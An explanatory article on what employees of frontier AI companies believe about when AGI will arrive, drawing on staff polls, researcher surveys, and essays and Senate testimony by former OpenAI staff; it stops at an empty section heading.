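# What ordinary staff at frontier AI companies believe about when AGI will arrive

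## What a timeline belief is, and whose beliefs are in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about exactly where that line lies, and some think existing systems have already crossed it. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or another stated level of AI capability, will arrive.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The heads of these labs often state their timelines in public. Their employees' timelines are much harder to find, although those employees build the systems and usually work with a new model before anyone outside the company does. Reports that "people at the labs" expect AGI by some year are common, but they mean little unless the reader knows which people, what kind of forecast they gave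 and what they meant by AGI.

### Who the staff are

Ordinary staff are employees below the founders and top executives. Researchers design the experiments that lead to new models, and engineers build the software and computing clusters that run those experiments. Safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities and study how to keep them under control, while policy staff deal with governments. The labs also employ salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and operations staff, who may have firm views about AGI without seeing the research directly.

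Anthropic has the best-documented headcount. It grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) also puts the workforce at around 5,300. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. The Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported in March 2026 that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the new jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*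 (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit and xAI belong to larger companies, and reliable recent counts for them are hard to find.

These totals show what share of the workforce the samples in later sections cover. Twenty respondents at Anthropic are fewer than one employee in 250, and a thousand are nearly one in five. How a company picks its respondents usually matters more than the fraction it reaches, since a few hundred people chosen at random would represent the workforce better than a thousand volunteers. Older polls also miss recent hires. At least 4,360 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees joined after the end of 2024, so even a poll of every employee at that time would have missed more than four in five current staff.

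### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest timeline is a single year, but it is also the hardest to interpret. An engineer who says "2030" may mean the most likely year, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing, or the earliest year they consider plausible. A probability by a date, such as a 25% chance by 2027, is clearer but incomplete, since someone who gives it may think AGI is nearly certain by 2032 or may doubt that it will come this century.

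A full distribution attaches probabilities to several dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The 50% year, 2034, is his median forecast. The middle half of his probability covers the 18 years from 2027 to 2045, a spread that the median alone doesn't show.

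People also forecast narrower events, such as the year in which AI could do their own job. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers, asking some of them when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for the first three jobs and an earlier date for their own.

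For lab staff the corresponding event is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI. A person can expect it soon and still be unsure about AGI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would turn from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that. An employee's forecast about the automation of coding therefore cannot be used as a forecast about AGI.

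Two people with the same beliefs about when AGI will arrive can give dates decades apart if they are asked different questions. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in October 2023 gave a combined 10% chance by 2027 and 50% chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Suppose two engineers at the same lab both held exactly this view at the time. A reporter asks one of them how soon it could happen. She gives the year by which she sees a 10% chance, and the headline reads "Lab engineer: AI could outdo humans by 2027". Another reporter asks her colleague for his best guess. He gives the year by which he sees a 50% chance, and the headline reads "Lab engineer expects human-level AI in 2047".

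A little arithmetic shows how much else the same belief can yield. If the event has a constant chance of happening in each year that it has not yet happened, the probability that it has arrived by year *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−(*t* − 2023)/24)

This formula is a simplification, but it gives a probability of 11% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, close to both of the survey's figures. It corresponds to a chance of about 2.8% a year. The probability reaches 25% in 2033 but doesn't reach 75% until 2071. The most likely single year is 2024, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then. The average date is about 2058, because the curve has a long tail. Someone with this belief could answer "which year?" with 2024, 2047 or 2058 without contradicting themselves.

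How a question is asked also changes the belief people report. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability at fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. Grace and colleagues found that people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. An employee who answers "when do you expect it?" and one who answers "how likely is it by 2030?" may therefore differ only because they were asked different questions.

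### What counts as AGI

The choice of event can move the date much further. AI Impacts sent its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Of the respondents, 1,714 forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines working without human help could do every task better than people and at lower cost. Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

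To combine the answers, the group fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average crossed 50%. Later writers often call this year the median, though it is not the middle answer among respondents. It was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The years at which the averages crossed 10% were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

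The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation immediately or soon afterwards. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not claim to know its cause. They note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also reached the question about all occupations after a series of questions on particular jobs, including one where they had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. This may well have brought the hardest cases to mind.

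Some respondents may have assumed the question included adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording excludes adoption. If forecasting specialists can read it that way, busy researchers filling in a questionnaire can too.

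The survey contains one hint about which date deserves more weight. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they began working in it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human-level performance, which is close to the 24 years from the answers about tasks and far from the 93 years from the answers about occupations. This check is rough because it assumes steady progress and considers each area separately.

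The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates the rounds to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

| Survey round | 50% year, all tasks | 50% year, all occupations | Gap in years | Source |
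|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | Portfolio |

These estimates are old, and they are poor evidence of what lab staff think. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, about 21 months before it published them. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its survey sample. This matters if lab researchers think differently from the rest of the field, and Field and colleagues found signs that they do. The academics they interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capability than the researchers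 from frontier labs. On that evidence, a survey with more lab researchers would probably have produced earlier dates, though 25 interviews are too few to estimate how much earlier.

"Every task" is also a far stricter standard than most people at the labs have in mind for AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it a very high bar and pointed out that it includes physical as well as intellectual work. The news outlet Cybernews used a looser definition when it polled 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists, and a further 24.3% expected it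 within two years. The poll is small and was taken after nearly two more years of AI progress than AI Impacts' latest round, so the definition cannot account for the whole difference. But the definition still matters, because nobody could plausibly say that machines already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Forecasts also differ in whether they are about what AI could do or what it actually does in the economy. Alexander gives an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. An employee who shared his view might say "2034" when thinking of AI's capabilities and a date in the 2040s when thinking of its use in the workplace.

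### The kinds of evidence

What is publicly known about the timelines of lab staff comes from six kinds of source, each with its own limits.

- An internal poll can reach employees whom no outsider could question, but the public often learns of it second-hand, without the exact wording or the number of replies.
- A departing employee's essay can set out a forecast together with the reasoning behind it, though it is no guide to the views of the colleagues who stayed.
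- Posts by serving employees tie a view to a name and a date, and they come only from people who are willing to speak where their employer can read them.
- In an interview the questioner can ask what a person means by AGI and why they expect it when they do, but a dozen or two dozen conversations cannot yield a percentage for a whole company.
- A leaked message can reveal what staff tell one another in private, without showing how many of them agree or what the rest of the conversation contained.
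- A published staff survey can put a number on a view, and it leaves unknown what the employees who did not answer believe.

Two interview projects illustrate the limits of such material. In the study by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is good evidence that the worry is common among leading researchers, but it does not mean that 80% of lab employees share it. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews and has released 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. As SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative and that safety team members are over-represented. Some interviewees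 estimated the chance of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. These estimates are not timelines, since a person can think AGI is very dangerous and still expect it to be decades away.

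## 2019 to 2023: the first reported internal polls

### The vote at OpenAI

The earliest public report of a staff poll on AGI at a frontier lab appears to be journalist Karen Hao's (2020) article for MIT Technology Review, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*. Hao reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Staff mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely. Half the lab bet that AGI was likely within 15 years.

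Hao had spent three days at the company's office. Her article came out in the week of 18 February 2020, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). If the latest vote took place in 2019 or early 2020, the 15 years end in 2034 or 2035.

Hao's passage on the vote does not include the ballot wording, the definition of AGI or the turnout, so the result is hard to interpret precisely. "Half the lab" may mean half of those who took part, and employees may simply have written down a year each. If everyone voted and "likely" meant a probability above 50%, the middle employee's median forecast was about 15 years.

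People also answer a party game differently from a questionnaire. They may think less about their answers, and they may try to impress colleagues who will see them, though they have little reason to impress investors or the press. The result is hard to check with the staff. Many of the people Hao interviewed insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation, according to a passage of her article quoted in the forum thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*.

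Even so, the vote suggests that many at OpenAI expected AGI much sooner than the wider field did. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2061, though the survey used a stricter standard, under which AI had to be able to do every task. No similar vote at DeepMind seems to have been publicly reported.

### Google's internal markets

Google collected its employees' forecasts on a much larger scale through prediction markets, in which people bet on whether an event will happen and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), by the former Google engineer Dan Schwarz, describes two of these markets. Prophit opened to employees in April 2005, and about 20% of them placed bets over the next three years. It shut down in 2011. Schwarz launched its successor, Gleangen, in April 2020, and by late 2022 about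 15,000 people, or 8% of the workforce, had used it. Both markets offered prizes for good forecasts.

There is no public sign that anyone asked about AGI on Gleangen, Google's internal prediction market, though such a question could have drawn more answers than any other staff poll of the period. In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model teams ran a forecasting contest on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The questions he recalls were about nearer events, such as whether Google would build LLMs into Gmail by spring 2023 and how many parameters its next model would have. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that most of the market's content was confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out an AGI question. But AGI is an awkward subject for a market, because traders would have to wait years for a payout and the organisers would need a test of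 whether AGI had arrived that everyone accepted.

Schwarz's account does give a reason to care what ordinary staff think. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months into the contest, and its success left Google's top executives scrambling to respond. Schwarz writes that most employees who worked closely on LLMs, or who used Google's own unreleased model, were much less surprised. This is his recollection, and he had built a tool for passing staff knowledge up to management, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion. Foreseeing a good chatbot also doesn't require any special insight into AGI.

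Bo Cowgill, one of Prophit's founders, analysed the market's first two and a half years and found its probabilities well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. But he also found that employees overestimated how often things would turn out well for Google, and that people who sat within a few feet of each other placed similar bets. Schwarz later found the same good calibration and optimism in Gleangen. Staff who see AGI as a success for their employer may therefore expect it too early, and twenty people in one office may hold far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

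Anthropic also has an internal prediction market, which Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced at a forecasting conference in the summer of 2024. Employees at Google and Anthropic can bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, a newsletter item citing The Information.

### Conjecture's survey of its own staff

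Conjecture, a London AI safety company much smaller than OpenAI, surveyed its employees in April 2023 and published the first detailed numbers on 22 May. It was not a frontier lab, and its staff had no early access to the most capable models. But Conjecture (2023) includes the survey questions, the number of people who skipped them and a list of weaknesses in the method, none of which is available for the vote at OpenAI.

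Maris Sala, who ran the survey, received 23 responses from people across the company's teams. Her question on timelines used the definition of AGI from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. That definition requires a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. Each respondent adjusted a probability curve on a screen, which gave the years by which they thought AGI had a 25%, 50% (the median) and 75% chance of arriving.

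Five people did not answer the timeline question, one of them because they rejected its premise. The other 18 gave median estimates between 2027 and 2035, with clusters at 2030 and 2035. All of them gave AGI at least a 25% chance of arriving by 2030. The years by which they thought it 75% likely had a median of 2039 but ranged from 2029 to 2300, as a few respondents left room for AGI to take centuries.

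Even if all five people with missing answers thought AGI would never arrive, the median answer among the 23 would still be no later than 2035. It would be the twelfth earliest, which falls within the group of 18, none of whom gave a later date. This calculation doesn't cover employees who did not respond to the survey at all.

A bigger problem is that respondents could see the public Metaculus forecast, which stood at 2031. Sala thought it had probably anchored the answers, meaning that people started from that year and adjusted it. The answers cluster on either side of 2031, at years ending in 0 and 5, so respondents did not simply copy the forecast. They may have rounded it or reached their dates independently. Showing the forecast to only half the respondents would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, though with 18 answers the comparison would have been rough. Sala also suspected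 that people had concentrated on their median and paid less attention to the 25% and 75% years.

Respondents also estimated the risk of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 70% when the cause was people's inability to control AI, and 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse. No answer was below 10%.

### Would they have said this anyway?

One reader commented that the results would have looked much the same whatever the truth about AI. Connor Leahy had co-founded Conjecture to work on safety in a world with very short timelines, and the reader recalled that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 90%. Because organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders, the reader expected Conjecture's staff to hold milder versions of his views even if AGI was a long way off. The reader added that the same numbers from employees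 of Facebook's AI group would be much stronger evidence.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument precise:

new odds = old odds × P(answers if AGI is near) / P(answers if AGI is far off)

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2035, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that Conjecture's staff had a 95% chance of giving these answers if AGI was near and a 90% chance if it was not. The ratio of those chances is about 1.06, so the reader's probability rises only to 26%. If the chances for Facebook's staff were 30% and 5%, the ratio would be 6 and the probability would rise to 67%. These inputs are invented, but the argument holds as long as the first ratio is close to 1 and the second is well above 1.

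The first half of the argument holds up fairly well. Conjecture's staff gave a median risk estimate of 70% and its co-founder, Leahy, was at about 90%, as the reader predicted. The dates fit less well. If Leahy's choice of staff alone explained their views, their dates should have differed from the public forecast, but they were close to those of Metaculus users. The anchor could have hidden a difference, though, and Metaculus users who forecast AI in their spare time are also a selected group. The published researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed six months later gave much later dates.

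The views of Facebook's staff would have been better evidence for two reasons. They worked at a company that trained large models, so they might have known things the public did not. Any influence from the leadership also probably made them more sceptical. Fortune (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, Meta, said in early 2025 that scaling up LLMs would not by itself produce human-level AI. His claim was about method, not dates, but a researcher who expected LLMs to become AGI within a few years would have been a more natural fit elsewhere. For the same reason, late dates from Facebook's staff would have been weak evidence that AGI was far off. Early dates would also have been somewhat weaker evidence if the staff had seen the Metaculus forecast before answering.

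Nobody seems to have published a survey of Facebook's AI staff that included such a question. The vote at OpenAI falls somewhere between the two cases, because employees there worked on advanced models but had joined a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI.

The objection is about whether Conjecture's results are evidence that AGI is near. The results are still evidence of what Conjecture's employees believed, however they came to work there, but it would be a mistake to treat their views as typical of people who work on AI.

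### One employee's forecast, revised

Alex Irpan was closer to the Facebook case. He worked on robotics at Google for eight years, a job that did not require any belief in early AGI. In August 2020 he published a forecast on his blog, updating one he had made in 2015, and he revised it again in January 2024 (Irpan 2024). In 2020 and 2024 he defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work. He later clarified that AI doing 95% of everyone's work would count, even if no job disappeared entirely.

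| Chance that AGI has arrived | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in August 2020 | Forecast in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

His probability of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2024, but his median stayed at 2045, so a poll of medians alone would have shown no change. The later forecast is also smoother. The 2020 figures imply an annual chance of about 0.7% until 2035 and nearly 6% after that, while the 2024 figures imply about 2% at first and about 4% between 2035 and 2045.

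He made the change mainly because of scaling, the practice of making models more capable by giving them more computing power and data. He had long weighed whether scaling would be enough for AGI or would stop working and leave the field needing new ideas, which would take a long time. In 2015 he guessed that half of progress towards AGI would come from computing power and half from better algorithms. He raised computing power's share to 65% by 2020 and to about 80% by 2024. He brought the 10% year forward because AGI might not be far off if scaling kept working, but left the 50% and 90% years unchanged because the wait would still be long if it stopped.

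He had also overestimated how many new ideas it would take to make use of scale. In 2020 he doubted that a system trained to predict the next word could easily learn to follow a user's intentions. But further training on examples of instructions and good responses was enough to produce something close to that. A small model trained this way could outperform a model more than a hundred times its size that lacked this training.

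Another reason came from 2020, when he had argued against his own view by writing the most plausible story he could of AGI arriving soon. Someone would build an AI product useful enough that people paid for it, the revenue would fund larger models, and researchers would concentrate on the few methods that improved with scale. He judged this unlikely at the time. By 2024, he wrote, everything he had thought unlikely had happened. The supply of data remained uncertain, since the labs had already used much of the public internet. His faster scenario depended heavily on models producing text good enough to train their successors, and he accepted that this might fail or bring diminishing returns.

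Irpan insisted that fitting in was not why he thought AGI could come soon. His forecasts offer some support for this, since they were close to those of researchers outside the company. The years by which he gave AGI a 10% and a 50% chance were each within two years of those in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, though the survey used a stricter definition. In 2020, he also gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, a few months after Hao reported that half of OpenAI thought it likely in that time.

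In August 2024, after moving to Google DeepMind's AI safety team, Irpan (2024) wrote that he expected AGI sooner than the general public did, but later than people working directly on frontier LLMs did. Some people had told him that a 10% chance of AGI within five years was crazy because it was too high, and others because it was too low.

Daniel Kokotajlo was among the employees who expected AGI sooner. While working at OpenAI, he took part in *AI Timelines*, a published discussion with Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Each gave a median forecast for when AI could do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Their forecasts differed this much even though all three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Because Kokotajlo was the only lab employee among them,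 it is impossible to tell whether working at OpenAI had shortened his timeline or whether he already had a short one when he joined.

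## 2024: essays and testimony by departing employees

Kokotajlo was one of several people who left OpenAI in 2024 and spoke publicly about how soon AGI might come. Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders had done research on controlling advanced AI, Miles Brundage had advised the company on policy, and Steven Adler had worked on safety. Their statements are more detailed than any internal poll, and some describe what colleagues expected. But all five came from one company, and none had worked mainly on making models more capable, so they are a poor sample of lab staff.

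### Their own forecasts

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. The company fired him in April 2024, and on 4 June he released a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". According to AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, by AGI he meant AI that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, without needing physical skills. Readers could reasonably take "strikingly plausible" to mean a probability of 20% or 60%.

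He summarised his reasoning in a seminar abstract, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. He put the growth in computing power at about half an order of magnitude a year and the gain from better algorithms at about the same. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two trends combine as follows over *n* years:

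growth in effective computing power = 10^(0.5*n*) × 10^(0.5*n*) = 10^*n*

In "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He added gains from "unhobbling", which means letting a model make better use of the abilities it has, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years and ended in 2023, so by his reasoning another jump of the same size would come in 2027.

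Besides the arithmetic, the conclusion depends on another factor of 10,000 producing as large a jump as the last one did, and on that jump leading from a smart high-schooler to a professional AI researcher. School ages are only a rough measure of the jump's size or its endpoint. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's assumptions needed further scrutiny. The argument also relies on trends that people outside the labs could estimate, so Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI makes it only slightly more credible.

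Kokotajlo gave the only median forecast in the group. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work there included forecasting AI progress. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He has recalled that his median in 2021 was about 2030, so he already had a short timeline when he joined.

Saunders, who resigned in February 2024 after three years of alignment research at OpenAI, was more cautious. He testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He thought it plausible that AGI could be built "in as little as three years", which is an earliest date rather than a best guess.

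His main evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days before. He had trained for years in his youth for an international programming competition, and OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. But according to OpenAI's announcement, the system reached the gold-medal score only when it could submit 10,000 attempts per problem instead of the 50 that contestants get.

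At the end of the hearing, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders replied that he saw "at least a 10% chance" of something potentially catastrophic within about three years, though it would probably take longer (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). This did not quite answer the question, since a system could be catastrophically dangerous without being AGI. Neither of the two other witnesses who had worked at large AI companies gave a date. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, suggested that the answer might not matter much for policy.

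Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, and his last role was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In his October 2024 essay, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he thought it likely that AI could make a comfortable early retirement easily achievable in "the coming years (not decades)". He gave no date for AGI, a term he considered overloaded.

He was far more definite two months later, on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. In *Time's Up for AI Policy* he wrote that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain" to be built and deployed within the next few years. He expected this to come from much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), larger data centres, agents that can use computers and the growing automation of AI research. He thought none of this required a new paradigm, though he admitted he had no airtight argument.

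Adler gave no forecast of when AGI would arrive, although he often appears in lists of insiders who think it is close. He left in mid-November 2024 after four years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025), and announced it on X the following January. He had led safety research and programmes for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him as "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and unsure whether humanity would survive until he needed retirement savings. That suggests he feared a disaster within a few decades, but it doesn't show when he expected AGI.

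Avital Balwit was still working at Anthropic, as chief of staff to its chief executive, when the magazine Palladium published her essay *My Last Five Years of Work* in May 2024. She ranked below the top executives but worked unusually closely with one of them. She wrote that the next three years might be the last in which she worked, and that AI would first excel at work done online. Part of her reason was that each new model she saw at the company was more capable and general than the one before. Like Saunders, she was describing a possibility, but hers was the end of her own employment, which might come some time after AGI.

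### What they reported about colleagues

These former employees know their own beliefs best. Their accounts of what other people at the labs expected are more useful for estimating staff opinion, but those accounts depend on whom they talked to.

Helen Toner gave the most informative description, though she was never on OpenAI's staff. She sat on its nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, and testified alongside Saunders. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she defined AGI as AI roughly as smart as a human and said that scientists and engineers at the leading companies treated it as an entirely serious goal. She said many of those involved thought it achievable "within 10 or 20 years", and some "in as little as 1-3 years".

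Board members mostly meet executives, but Toner also cited extensive relationships with researchers and leaders across the industry from eight years of work on AI policy. She was therefore well placed to know that both views existed, but less so to know how common they were. She gave no numbers, so "many" and "some" could mean 60% and 30% of the staff, or 20% and 2%. Thinking that AGI could be achieved within 20 years is also a weaker belief than expecting that it will be.

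In his opening remarks at the hearing, Senator Blumenthal mentioned the idea that AGI might come in 10 or 20 years, then said that "now one to three years has been the latest prediction". He presented the shorter forecast as having replaced the longer one, whereas Toner's written testimony describes them as views that different people held at the same time.

After giving his own estimate of a 10% chance within three years, Saunders said in a single sentence that he thought "a lot of people inside of OpenAI" would also talk about similar things. He had spent three years there and could have heard such conversations himself. But he worked on alignment, a field that attracts people who take the risks of advanced AI seriously, and he had been gone for seven months. His colleagues could also have talked about "similar things" without accepting his estimate.

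A column in the Oman Observer quotes Brundage, after he had left, as saying that over the past year or two "short timelines", meaning the belief that AGI would probably be built this decade, had become "a near-consensus". This is hard to reconcile with Toner's account, in which many people were thinking of 10 or 20 years. Some opinions may have changed after OpenAI announced o3, three months after she testified. Brundage and Toner may also have been describing different groups, since he did not specify in the quoted remark whether he meant lab staff, policy researchers or the wider San Francisco AI scene.

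Toner's longer range runs from 2034 to 2044, which includes the date of about 2035 implied by the OpenAI staff vote that Hao reported in 2020. If she is right, many lab staff may hardly have changed their forecasts in four and a half years, whereas Brundage's remark implies a large shift. Neither account is precise enough to show how much staff forecasts changed.

Brundage knew OpenAI's leaders better, because his job was to advise executives and the board. He wrote in his leaving essay that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think this was controversial among the company's leadership. This is credible evidence of how a few senior people viewed readiness, but it doesn't show when they expected AGI, since they could agree that they were unprepared whether they expected it in 2027 or 2040.

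Another remark suggests that many people at the labs did not share the departing employees' sense of urgency. *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of Rose-Hulman course slides, quotes Aschenbrenner's essay as saying that "perhaps a few hundred people" had situational awareness, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. The labs employed far more people than that, so his number, taken literally, implies that most lab employees did not see things as he did. But he cannot have counted them, and the claim flatters readers who agree with him.

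Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and told OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI" (Fortune, 2024), which suggests he thought they had not yet done so. Kokotajlo had also disagreed with colleagues, in his case about "takeoff", the speed at which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had predicted a very slow takeoff. Kokotajlo expected a fast one and, answering a question while still at OpenAI, said he thought "a lot of people in OpenAI" were mistaken.

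Saunders attached to his testimony a 2024 open letter that he and other current and former lab employees had signed, which stated that AI companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do. Brundage wrote that the companies had no "secret insight" that explained their employees' confidence, and that the evidence was all in the open. Both statements can be true, because a secret test result may not change anyone's view of the long-term trend. But an example in Brundage's leaving essay weakens his claim. He wrote that people inside the labs had known for some years that a model can perform better if it uses more computing power while answering, and that public analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun.

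Brundage found it easier to take AGI seriously inside the industry but did not know exactly why, since the gap between the labs' best models and the public ones was not large. If he is mostly right about that gap, staff forecasts deserve less extra weight than the forecasters' jobs suggest. Using the models every day may teach people something that reading about them does not, but working among people who all expect AGI soon could also make it easier to take seriously.

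### What leaving changes

Former employees can speak more freely, although OpenAI had asked Saunders to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. Brundage had found the limits on what he could publish too tight. He also wanted to be less biased, and he observed that people often dismiss industry claims of rapid progress as hype. His forecast became bolder in the two months after he left, but o3 also appeared in that period, so his departure may have had little to do with the change.

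Leaving also selects for alarm. Saunders told the Senate that he was not comfortable working for a company that did not take the possibility of danger within three years seriously enough. An equally worried colleague who thought AGI was 30 years away would have had less reason to resign, and someone who expected it soon and looked forward to it would have had none. Suppose that 20% of a lab's employees expect AGI within three years, and that these people are five times as likely as the others to quit and publish their reasons. Their share of the published accounts is

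(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 56%

The example uses invented inputs, but it shows how a minority view can look like the majority's. Departures also change the makeup of the remaining staff. According to Nolan, Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

Balwit had not left out of alarm, but the period she had in mind was as short as Saunders's, which is evidence against the idea that only disaffected employees gave such short timelines. However, hers is a single essay by an aide to the chief executive, so it doesn't show how many colleagues agreed. Employees who expected to work for decades more would have had no reason to write one like it.

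Some of these former employees went on to build careers on their forecasts. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay. The fund gave him a reason both to be right about AI and to persuade investors that AGI was near. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Brundage moved into policy advocacy, and in his leaving essay he explained why timelines mattered to that work. He had once argued that forecasting was not necessarily a good use of people's time, but had come to think that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. He may well have been right about policymakers, but anyone who believes this has a motive to stress the early dates.

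### How the forecasts have fared

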